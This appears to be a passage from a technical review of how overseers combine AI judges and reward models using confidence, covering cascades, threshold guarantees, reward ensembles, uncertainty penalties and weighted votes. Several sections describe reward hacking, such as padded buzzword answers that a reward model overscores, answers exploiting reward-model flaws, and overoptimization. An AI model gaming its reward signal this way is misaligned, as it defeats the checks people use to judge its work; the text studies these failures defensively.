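The confidence a model states may not match the probability it assigned to its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered questions from eight classification tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They did not grade other systems' answers.

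The correlation between stated confidence and internal probability averaged only 0.135 across individual questions. It was 0.48 when the experimenters first averaged both measures over each combination of model, task and prompt. Stated confidence therefore tracks internal probability somewhat across these combinations but hardly at all across individual answers, which is the level that matters for a rule that weights judges item by item.

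One reason stated confidence doesn't track internal probability more closely is that both bunch near the top of the scale, especially in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. If a model rates nearly every answer 9 or 10, its ratings can't reflect smaller changes in its internal probabilities. Stated confidence also had a larger calibration error in instruction-tuned models than in base models (28.7 points against 19.1).

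Agreement between a model's stated and internal confidence doesn't show that its answer is right. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, the models had fairly low accuracy, yet the two matched unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have depended on how familiar the names looked.

Whether token probabilities or stated confidence works better for judging seems to depend on the model. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4-turbo on pairs of chatbot answers and found an AUROC of 0.64 for token probabilities and 0.55 for stated confidence, with almost equal calibration errors of about 22 points. Hsiao compared how well scores based on the two measures held up on summaries when the quality being judged was more subjective. Token probabilities did better for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and stated confidence did better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Since some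 developers no longer provide token probabilities, an overseer with a mixed panel may have to use them for one judge and stated confidence for another, and would then be weighting different quantities against each other.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

An overseer can avoid comparing judges' confidence by using a cascade. A cheap judge grades every item. The overseer accepts the verdicts whose confidence reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a stronger judge. The overseer uses the cheap judge's confidence only to rank that judge's own verdicts. If that judge reported 70% wherever it now reports 90%, the overseer could accept the same verdicts by lowering the threshold.

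Li and colleagues used Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 as the stronger one, with a threshold of 90%. Across 4,850 items from three benchmarks, Jev reached the threshold on 77%. On those items Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the remaining 23%, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. The accuracy of the cascade is therefore

0.772 × 94.7% + 0.228 × 75.0% = 90.2%

GPT-6 alone scored 90.0%, at three times the cost.

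In an earlier version of the paper, the cascade kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its cost on 510 pairs not used to choose the threshold. The authors later enlarged this set to 1,610 pairs, mostly by adding easier ones from RewardBench. On the larger set, the cascade scored 93.4% at 41% of GPT-6's cost, while GPT-6 scored 92.5%. The cascade can beat GPT-6, the stronger judge, because Jev and GPT-6 make some different mistakes, and Jev tends to have low confidence when it is wrong.

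Jev is weak when a judge must work out a result for itself. It was right on 68% of logic puzzles, compared with 96% for GPT-6, and it trailed by 14 points on mathematics and 13 on code. But it was also less confident on these items, so the cascade escalated many of them. On the JudgeBench pairs, the cascade escalated 65%, which kept it within 0.7 points of GPT-6's accuracy but limited the savings to a third of the cost.

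Elaborately written wrong answers are a greater danger, because Jev often stays confident about them. On RM-Bench, its AUROC was 0.87 when the right answer was more elaborate and 0.76 when the wrong answer was. In the second case, a cascade with the 90% threshold scored one point below GPT-6. A 99% threshold would close the gap but would send 76% of the pairs to GPT-6. No threshold would help with the responses without a reference text, where Jev's AUROC was 0.50.

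A cascade gains accuracy over its stronger judge only when it accepts a correct answer from the cheap judge on an item the stronger judge would get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found few such items when judges graded essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria. With three inexpensive language models as the fallback, no cascade that began with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. They conclude that cascades mainly save money.

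### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues show how an overseer can choose a threshold that meets a target for agreement with people. The overseer needs a set of items that people have already labelled, drawn from the same source as the items the judge will grade. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with a very high threshold. Count the verdicts that reach it, n, and the number of those that disagree with the human label, k.
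2. Find the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible. This is the largest R at which k or fewer disagreements in n verdicts would occur with probability at least δ.
3. Lower the threshold and repeat, stopping before R exceeds the permitted rate α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge will then agree with people on at least 1 − α of the verdicts the overseer accepts. This guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a measure that ranks verdicts poorly will leave the overseer few to accept.

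If none of the judge's n accepted verdicts disagrees with the labels, R is the solution to (1 − R)ⁿ = δ. When α and δ are both 10%, 21 accepted verdicts are slightly too few, because R is 10.4%, but 22 are enough, because R falls to 9.9%. Lowering α to 1% while keeping δ at 10% would require 230.

The margin for chance matters in practice. Jung and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled examples per trial. They aimed for 90% agreement and allowed a 10% chance of missing that target (δ). Their cascade of three older models met the target in 90.8% of trials and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs. Accepting every GPT-4-turbo verdict with at least 90% confidence met the target in 42.0% of trials. Using the lowest GPT-4-turbo confidence threshold that met the target on the labelled examples, with no margin, succeeded in 47.5%.

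Li and colleagues found a similar result with newer models. When they chose thresholds without a margin, the cascade was more than two points less accurate than GPT-6 in 40% to 50% of simulated trials, however many labels they used. With a margin and about 100 labels, that fell to about 5% of trials. They then tested this stricter method on 570 pairs from two new sets of difficult items, choosing a separate threshold for each set. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy on both sets, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

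The guarantee applies to accepted verdicts on average. If a small share of items have elaborately written wrong answers, the judge could fail on most of them and still meet the overall target. The guarantee also no longer holds if the mix of items changes after the overseer sets the threshold. And because it concerns agreement with people, it is a weaker assurance on tasks that people find hard to grade.

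### When people follow the more confident partner

Psychologists have tested the maximum-confidence rule on people. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs of volunteers watch two brief displays and decide which contained a patch with higher contrast. Each person decided alone, and if they disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision. Pairs who were similarly good at the task did better together than their better member did alone, but when one partner was much worse, the pair did worse than its better member.

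A simple model accounts for both results. Each person sees the true difference in contrast plus some noise with standard deviation σ, and expresses confidence as the perceived difference divided by σ. The pair adds these two signed figures, so whoever is more confident wins the argument. If a person's sensitivity is s = 1/σ, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equal partners gain 41% in sensitivity, the most any rule could give them. But the pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has at least 41% of the better one's sensitivity. The best rule would weight each member's perceived difference by 1/σ², where σ is that member's noise, as in precision weighting. It would never do worse than the better member. When members express confidence as a multiple of their own noise, they weight each difference by only 1/σ, so the weaker partner gets too much influence even when both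 report their confidence honestly.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people without having them talk to each other and took the more confident member's answer to each question. These answers were more accurate than the better member's on questions that most people answered correctly, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong.

Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident when they give the common answer. People who face the same question draw on many of the same considerations, and they feel sure when the ones that come to mind agree. Suppose 60% of the considerations favour the right answer. Each person thinks of five, follows the majority, and is more confident the more one-sided the five are. One person is then right 68% of the time, and the more confident of two people is right 73% of the time. If only 40% of the considerations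 favour the right answer, these figures fall to 32% and 27%. Picking the more confident person therefore favours the common answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### Confidence and consensus among AI judges

AI models trained on similar data might likewise share considerations. Running a judge ten times and counting its verdicts also resembles Koriat's account of how people arrive at their confidence. If the comparison holds, the most confident judge on a panel will usually agree with the majority and rarely correct it.

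Rao and Callison-Burch provide some evidence for this. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings (84 in all) and checked how three language models had rated the same items. Of the 252 ratings, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about 50%, based on how often each model made the same mistake on comparable items. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's kind, the figures were 87% and 48%.

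The figures from Li and colleagues show a similar pattern. Jev was right on 97.8% of the 2,332 items where it reported 100% confidence, which leaves about 51 errors. Jev and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so GPT-6 made nearly all of the same errors. When Jev's confidence was below 60%, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that Jev got wrong. A second judge could therefore correct many of Jev's low-confidence errors but almost none of its most confident ones.

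Some of these shared errors may be correct judgments marked wrong, because HaluEval contains wrong labels. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, human raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. Neither study separates the effect of consensus from that of easy items, and judges may be confident and agree simply because most such items are easy. The case for shared training is plausible but incomplete. Perplexity's developers used labels from GPT-5.6 Sol for part of the Decider's training data, and one of the three language models was a sibling of Sol, but TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained Jev on.

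If the pattern is general, the drug-dose case is unusual. The other two judges would normally agree with a judge that is 98% sure, but here both disagree.

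## Reward models that report their own uncertainty

Yan and colleagues applied the maximum-confidence rule to the heads of a single reward model, which they call a Bayesian Reward Model Ensemble. They also added a safeguard against the rule, and the safeguard accounts for most of the benefit in their experiments.

### Following the most confident head

The ensemble is a Llama 3 model with five output heads, each of which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every answer. Training has two stages:

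1. The developers train an ordinary reward model, with one head and one score, on preference comparisons.
2. They train the five heads to reproduce that model's opinions. If the first model puts 88% on people preferring answer y to answer z, the target score is 0.38α for y and −0.38α for z, where 0.38 is 0.88 minus one half and α is a constant that sets the scale. Each comparison goes to one randomly chosen head, so each head sees a fifth of the data.

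To score a new answer, a coefficient λ mixes the nominal reward, which comes from the head with the smallest σ, with the lowest score from any head:

reward = λ × nominal + (1 − λ) × lowest

Suppose the heads' means are 2.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and −1.0, and the first head reports the smallest σ. With λ = 1, the reward is 2.0, although the average of the five means is 0.58. The reward falls to 0.2 with λ = 0.4 and to −1.0 with λ = 0.

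The nominal reward is only as good as σ is at indicating which head is right. In the second stage, a head's score is a random draw, μ + aσ, where a comes from a standard bell curve, and training minimizes the squared distance between this draw and the target t. Yan and colleagues show that each step of this training tends to lower σ, and they take a low σ as a sign of confidence. But averaging the loss over the random draws gives

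(μ − t)² + σ²

The head's error appears only in the first term and σ only in the second, so the loss is lowest at σ = 0 however large the error is. At best, σ might stay higher on answers unlike any the head has trained on. A common alternative, the loss (μ − t)²/(2σ²) + ln σ, would tie σ to the error, because it is lowest when σ equals the error's size. But the target would still be the first model's opinion, so a small error would mean agreement with that model and not necessarily with people.

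### What the worst-case term adds

Yan and colleagues used the ensemble to train Llama 3 8B Instruct for 800 steps at six values of λ, then tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks. The averages below cover the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | 33.2% |
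| λ = 1 (most confident head only) | 63.0% | 31.5% |
| λ = 0.8 | 63.7% | 33.9% |
| λ = 0.6 | 63.9% | 36.4% |
| λ = 0.4 | 64.1% | 36.2% |
| λ = 0.2 | 64.0% | 35.7% |
| λ = 0 (lowest score only) | 64.0% | 35.7% |

Following only the most confident head barely improved the model on average and made it worse at mathematics. Using only the lowest score, which ignores σ, did better on 15 of the 16 benchmarks and tied on the other. The best mixture beat the lowest score by less than a tenth of a point on average, so nearly all of the gain came from the part of the formula that doesn't use the heads' stated confidence.

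Mixing in the worst case makes sense only if the most confident head is sometimes wrong and scores that are too high do more damage than scores that are too low. Yan and colleagues tested whether high scores do more damage by training one model on the highest score from any head and another on the lowest. The lowest score gave better results on 12 benchmarks and the highest on three. They suggest that a prompt usually has many good answers, so a model that misses one can still find another, while a model rewarded for a bad answer keeps moving in the wrong direction. Elasky and colleagues make a similar point about wrong approvals in debate.

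The lowest score may also help because it varies less. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the heads' scores with random numbers, which contained no information about the answers. The language model deteriorated most when its reward was a single random number, less when it was the lowest of the heads' random numbers, and least when it was always zero. The lowest of five random draws from a bell curve varies about a third less than a single draw, so training on it changes the model less.

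The ablations on the reward model itself are more favourable, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing the most confident head, which would require a comparison with a randomly chosen one. The most confident head picked the answer people preferred in 75.6% of test pairs, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary reward model, and the largest gap was in mathematics (77.1% against 75.3%). In the training experiments, averaging all five heads' scores gave results between those from using the lowest and highest scores, and the mixture with λ = 0.6 beat the average on most benchmarks where training made much difference.

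Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested the ensemble as a rival to their own method and got less favourable results. The ensemble picked the right answer on 81.4% of RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model. They then used each reward model to train a small Qwen model and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The best win rate was 40.7% with the ensemble and 49.1% with the ordinary reward model. Taking the lowest score from five separate ordinary reward models gave 50.3%.

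A team promoting a competing method may not have tuned the ensemble as carefully as its inventors would. But Sun and colleagues also found that the ensemble reported about the same uncertainty on ordinary chat as on material outside its training data, which included mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. This would be expected if training lowers σ everywhere, and it is evidence against the idea that σ at least measures how familiar an answer is.

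### Learning a variance from comparisons

People who compare two answers say which they prefer, but not how uncertain a reward model should be about each. Sun and colleagues train a reward model to learn this uncertainty from people's choices by giving each answer's reward a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference z between two rewards follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². To predict the chance that people prefer the first answer, the model averages the Bradley-Terry probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), over that distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made.

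Suppose two answers' means differ by 2. If σ is zero for both, the model gives an 88% probability that people choose the answer it ranks higher and 12% that they choose the other. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, these probabilities become 78% and 22%. Training therefore reduces σ when people chose the higher-ranked answer, because the uncertainty lowered the probability of their choice, and increases σ when they chose the other, because the uncertainty raised it. So the model should end up with wide distributions for the kinds of answers it often misranks. There is no reason to expect this from the loss in the Bayesian ensemble.

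The comparisons still determine σ only loosely. A difference of 1.24 with no uncertainty also gives 78%, so one pair can't show whether the model should report a large difference with low confidence or a smaller one with high confidence.

Sun and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels to test whether their model's uncertainty reflected unreliable data. Its average uncertainty rose as the share approached half, where the labels are pure noise, and fell beyond that, where most labels express the reversed preference. Neither the Bayesian ensemble's σ nor the disagreement among five ordinary reward models followed this pattern. Sun and colleagues' model also reported higher uncertainty on the unfamiliar kinds of text.

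They measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract ten times the average overlap from the answer's reward. They penalise overlap rather than σ itself because a wide distribution matters less when its mean is far from the others. With this penalty, the Qwen model's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 training steps, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps with the ordinary reward model. Subtracting a multiple of σ worked less well than the overlap penalty.

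The overlap measure can give an answer a smaller penalty even though its score distribution is wider. If a typical answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an answer with mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation overlaps with it by 0.97. An answer with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 overlaps by only 0.40, so it gets a smaller penalty. An answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model to earn an extreme score could also look certain by this measure, at least until the language model has produced many others like it.

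### Weakening the signal on doubtful answers

An overseer can also leave the scores unchanged but have the language model learn less from the uncertain ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this within Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. In GRPO, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Each answer's training signal, called its advantage, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

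The paper illustrates the problem using four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8. A long answer padded with buzzwords and bold type scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66, so the model learns to pad its answers.

The proposed reward model predicts a range for each answer's reward, using the median as the score. The developers adjust the ranges on held-out rated answers so that, for example, 90% of them contain the true rating. They convert the width of each range into a noise variance nᵢ². Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate s² of how much the answers really differ. The new advantage is

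[s² / (s² + nᵢ²)] × (rᵢ − mean) / s

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for an answer with a narrow range and close to 0 for one with a very wide range.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. Then s² is about 7, and the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.2, but the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.33. The mean still includes the score of 20 at full weight, so the good answer remains below average, and dividing by the smaller s increases its penalty. Training therefore rewards padding much less, but it still teaches the model to avoid the good answer.

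The paper reports experiments on the reward model only and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. On the half of the HelpSteer test answers with the narrowest ranges, the model's scores explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 36% for an ordinary model on a random half. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 79% and 56%. These tests used answers similar to the training data, but reinforcement learning produces answers that are less and less like that data, and the ranges may be less reliable for them.

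Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, instead limit how much training can change the probability of answers with uncertain scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty, called a KL penalty, from the reward when the model's answers drift from those of the starting model. Banerjee and colleagues multiply this penalty by the variance of the scores from several reward models, so answers whose scores vary more change less. In their motivating example, ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely varying scores to a short, factual answer about who created Superman.

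In a simulated choice among three options, the worst option had the noisiest score. Policies that ignored the scores' variances did worse than random choice 39% of the time, and using the variances reduced this to 0.15%. The simulation supplied the correct variances, but a real overseer would have to estimate them.

### Penalising disagreement

The variance in the Superman example measures disagreement, not stated confidence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested whether its three merging rules (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty) prevent overoptimization. Overoptimization occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising during training while the answers get worse.

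The experimenters trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. According to the large model, an ensemble improved the chosen answers by about 30% over a single small model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, picking answers by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum score or penalizing variance among the scores did not.

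In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum score across several reward models or penalizing the variance in their scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on its own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight among the K reward models to make an answer look worse, but who pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. The cost is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. The reward is the lowest total of weighted score and cost that the adversary can reach:

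reward = −β ln[(1/K) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary leaves the weights unchanged, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty for changing the weights disappears, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. The first two terms of the formula's expansion give the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty. These two terms are exact if the uncertainty about the reward follows a bell curve.

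Suppose four reward models score an answer at 2, 2, 2 and −2. The mean is 1, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 3.

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.31 | −2.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.86 | −14.00 |

At β = 1, the adversary puts 95% of the weight on the low score. The weighted average is then −1.79, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.12 for uneven weights gives −0.67. The variance penalty approximates the full formula well when β is large, but for β below 0.5 it gives this answer a lower reward than any of the four models did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. The variance is also hard to estimate, and with five models the typical error is about 71% of the true value.

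Lowering the reward for uncertainty is a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation with no adversary gives the same formula with β's sign reversed, so that uncertainty increases the reward. With β = 1, the four scores above would then give 1.72. Lowering the reward makes sense because training searches for answers with high scores, and some of those scores will be high by mistake.

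None of these rules gives a judge more weight for being confident. All except the mean lower an answer's reward when the judges disagree about it, and none can raise the reward above the average score. A single judge can have a large effect only by giving a low score, and the effect is the same whichever judge gives it. In the Bayesian ensemble, by contrast, a head with a high score and a small σ can raise the reward well above the average. The rules that penalise disagreement can suppress a good answer because of one mistaken low score, and they do not penalise an error that every judge makes.

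### Whether the uncertainty tracks error

Penalising disagreement helps only if judges disagree more when their scores are wrong, and disagreement can have causes unrelated to error. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions. If one ensemble member's scores drifted upward in this way, it would appear to disagree with the others about every answer. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that keeps its ensembles' scores centred on zero, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

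*RewardUQ* compared four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. The first trains an ensemble of small output heads on a frozen language model. The second trains an ensemble of lightweight adapters that modify all the model's layers. The third runs one model 20 times with random parts of its final layer switched off. The fourth uses a single Bayesian output head, whose uncertainty grows for answers unlike the training data. Each method produces a score and a range around it, which translates into a range for the probability that people prefer one answer to another.

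The predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated on RewardBench, with errors typically below 10 percentage points. The ranges appeared even better calibrated, with errors typically below 4 points. But the researchers had first discarded settings that failed a calibration threshold on validation data, so the results partly reflect that selection. The error for ranges also counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside them, so a useless range from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score.

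A second measure gives credit when the model ranks two answers correctly and their score ranges do not overlap, and subtracts credit when the ranking is wrong and the ranges do not overlap. No method was best throughout, and the choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Starting from a model that its developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs gave better results than starting from a general-purpose one, especially for methods that keep the language model frozen. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from such a starting model. Gains diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models.

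These experiments did not include heads that output their own variance, so they don't show whether such heads are more informative than disagreement. They also did not use the uncertainty in reinforcement learning.

An ensemble's average prediction can be well calibrated even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to its errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label next, and this worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but its uncertainty estimates were only weakly correlated with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model, and suggested that useful estimates might require pretraining several models.

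## Confidence-weighted votes in panels of language-model judges

Language-model judges usually return a verdict rather than a score. To use their confidence, an overseer has to convert it into a vote weight, and the formula determines how easily one confident judge can outvote several unsure ones.

### Five rules on one item

Suppose five judges compare two answers. Three prefer the first, with 55%, 60% and 65% confidence, and two prefer the second, with 90% and 95%. Most rules give each vote a weight that depends on its confidence c, and choose the answer with the larger total:

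| Rule | Weight of a vote | First answer | Second answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 3 | 2 | First |
| Square-root-weighted | √c | 2.32 | 1.92 | First |
| Confidence-weighted | c | 1.80 | 1.85 | Second |
| Entropy-weighted | c / H(c) | 1.87 | 5.24 | Second |
| Maximum-confidence | only the surest judge counts | – | 0.95 | Second |

The square root shrinks the differences between judges, so the larger group wins again. Entropy weighting exaggerates them by dividing by H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c), which measures how undecided a judge is between two options. H(c) is 1 at 50% and approaches zero as the judge becomes certain, so very sure judges get enormous weights.

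Tian and colleagues tested all of these except the maximum-confidence rule on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. Majority, confidence-weighted and square-root-weighted voting were each right on 80.0% of pairs, and entropy-weighted voting was right on 81.7%, a difference of six pairs. The best single judge scored 77.4%. Entropy weighting lowered the calibration error of the panel's combined confidence from 10.8 points to 8.5, and ordinary confidence weighting only to 10.4.

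### Why confidence weights seldom change the verdict

A judge choosing between two answers should be at least 50% sure of its choice, or it would have chosen the other. If each vote is weighted by confidence, two judges that agree have a combined weight of at least 1, and a lone opponent's weight can't exceed 1, so the weighted vote can never overturn the majority in a panel of three.

In larger panels, a confident minority can outvote the majority, but only if confidence varies a lot. If every judge reports between 80% and 100% and nine judges split five to four, the minority can at best tie, because the majority's weight is at least 5 × 0.8 = 4 and the minority's is at most 4. With eleven judges, a minority of five can win by 5 to 4.8 if all five report 100% and all six opponents report 80%. With square-root weights, a minority can win only if the panel has at least nineteen judges.

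Judges tend to report confidence near the top of the scale. Tian and colleagues give figures for ten judges, seven of which reported confidence above 85% on more than 70% of the JudgeBench pairs. When the weights are that similar, a confidence-weighted vote is close to an unweighted one.

### Log-odds weights and one overconfident judge

If each judge's vote is weighted by the log-odds of its confidence c, ln(c/(1 − c)), a single judge can outvote the others because the weight has no upper limit. In a panel of three, a lone dissenter wins if its odds of being right, c/(1 − c), exceed the product of the other two judges' odds. Two judges at 80% confidence each have odds of 4 to 1, so the dissenter needs odds above 16 to 1, or a confidence above 94.1%.

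That is the right threshold if all three reports are true and the errors are independent. Suppose instead that two judges are right 80% of the time and say so, while a third reports 98% on every item:

| Third judge's true accuracy | Majority or confidence-weighted vote | Log-odds vote on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95.4% | 98% |
| 60% | 83.2% | 60% |

The log-odds vote follows the third judge on every item. This gains 2.6 points if the judge's confidence is accurate and loses 23 if the judge is right only 60% of the time. The confidence-weighted vote avoids that loss because the judge's confidence barely affects it. If the log-odds come from a judge's known accuracy, as in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, the judge can't gain weight by reporting more confidence.

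### Averaging probabilities

An overseer who averages the judges' probabilities may seem to treat them equally, but the average is also a confidence-weighted vote. If rᵢ is the probability judge i gives to the first answer being better, the average favours that answer when

Σ (rᵢ − 0.5) > 0

Each judge therefore shifts the total toward its own choice by c − 0.5. A judge at 98% shifts it 4.8 times as much as one at 60%, a much larger ratio than in the ordinary confidence-weighted vote. A lone judge can overrule two others only if the two others' confidences add up to less than 150%. In the drug-dose case those two confidences add up to 125%, which is why the average rejected the answer.

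The rules differ widely in how many opponents at 80% a single judge at 98% can defeat:

| Rule | Weight at 80% | Weight at 98% | Opponents it can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square-root-weighted | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Confidence-weighted | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Average probability | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 3.89 | 2 |
| Entropy-weighted | 1.11 | 6.93 | 6 |
| Maximum-confidence | – | – | any number |

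The evidence on whether averaging beats counting votes is mixed. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, asked models to state a probability for every option in two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers. Averaging their probabilities did worse than majority voting in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The largest gap was for a panel of three frontier models on MMLU-Pro, where voting scored 87.0% and averaging scored 86.0%.

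GPT-5.4 probably accounts for much of that panel's loss. It was the least accurate of the three on MMLU-Pro, at 73.6%, and it put more than 70% probability on the wrong option in about four-fifths of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% and did so in about a quarter of its errors. Averaging gives GPT-5.4's confident errors more weight than Claude's less confident ones.

Zheng and Zhang also added five simulated members to the three real ones. When the new members were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics, majority voting was 71.6% accurate on economics questions and averaging was 67.4% accurate. When the new members were specialists, each accurate in one subject and unreliable elsewhere, averaging did better than majority voting in all three of the specialists' subjects. In business, for example, averaging scored 97.9% and majority voting scored 95.3%.

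Probabilities did help in a test of actual judging. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight small open models compare summaries in pairs, and ranked the summaries from the results. The correlation with human rankings was 0.473 using only the judges' votes and 0.494 using their probabilities. The best single judge did better than either, at 0.504. Qian and colleagues prove that fitting one ranking to all the judges' probabilities is the same as averaging the probabilities first, so the method can't correct for judges that use the probability scale differently.

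For several judges working alone, however, the votes gave a better ranking than the probabilities. Qian and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency. A judge may prefer summary one to two, two to three, and three to one, a cycle that no ranking can fit. Keeping only the direction of each preference removes some of this noise, as does averaging over eight judges.

### Panels with little to gain

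When all the judges pick the same answer, all these rules return it, even if it is wrong. Weights can help only on items where the judges disagree and the minority is right. *SLMJury* (2026) took majority votes from all ten three-judge panels of its five best small judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge, because strong judges share most of their errors.

Even weighting judges by their measured accuracy does little to improve such panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weights based on each judge's accuracy on labelled examples raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2% on one task and left it unchanged on three others. If the nine judges had erred independently, a simple majority vote would have scored about 94% on the first task.

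Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a panel of two to train a small Qwen model on medical questions. Each judge rated an answer from 1 to 5, and the overseer read the token probabilities of the five ratings to get an expected rating and a variance. The reward was a weighted average of the expected ratings, with weight

1 / (1 + variance)

A judge split evenly between two neighbouring ratings has a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 0.8, so these weights also stay between 0.8 and 1 unless a judge is split between more distant ratings. If one judge is certain of a 5 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 3, the weighted average is 3.89 and the plain average is 3.75.

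On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a model trained with confidence-weighted ratings from two judges scored 0.330, while a model trained with only one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.338. Training with a plain average of DeepSeek and a Gemini model gave 0.307. Scores rose above those from any single judge only when the overseer also excluded answers on which the two ratings were far apart. The best combination of weighting and exclusion reached 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges in the confidence-weighted panel, also graded HealthBench, which may have favoured models trained on its ratings. On a science test with fixed answers, the gain over the best single judge was smaller (41.2% against 40.6%). Liu and colleagues also tried giving all the weight to the more confident judge, which did worse than weighting by variance.

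### Several votes from one model

Weighting has worked better when all the votes come from one model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer questions from eight classification tasks, 16 times per question. An unweighted vote had an accuracy of 73.1%. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when the model also described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, and those votes counted 3, 2 and 1 respectively. It reached 78.3% when the model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 and that score was the weight.

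Zhang and colleagues call this a small, illustrative study. The prompt for the plain vote did not ask for confidence, so some of the gain could come from the difference in prompts. In their tests on open models, though, dropping the request for confidence did not change accuracy.

A model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still be useful for weighting its own answers to a question. They only need to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. If the model doubled every score, each answer's total would double and the same answer would win. But if one judge in a panel doubles its scores, its votes count twice as much relative to the other judges' votes.

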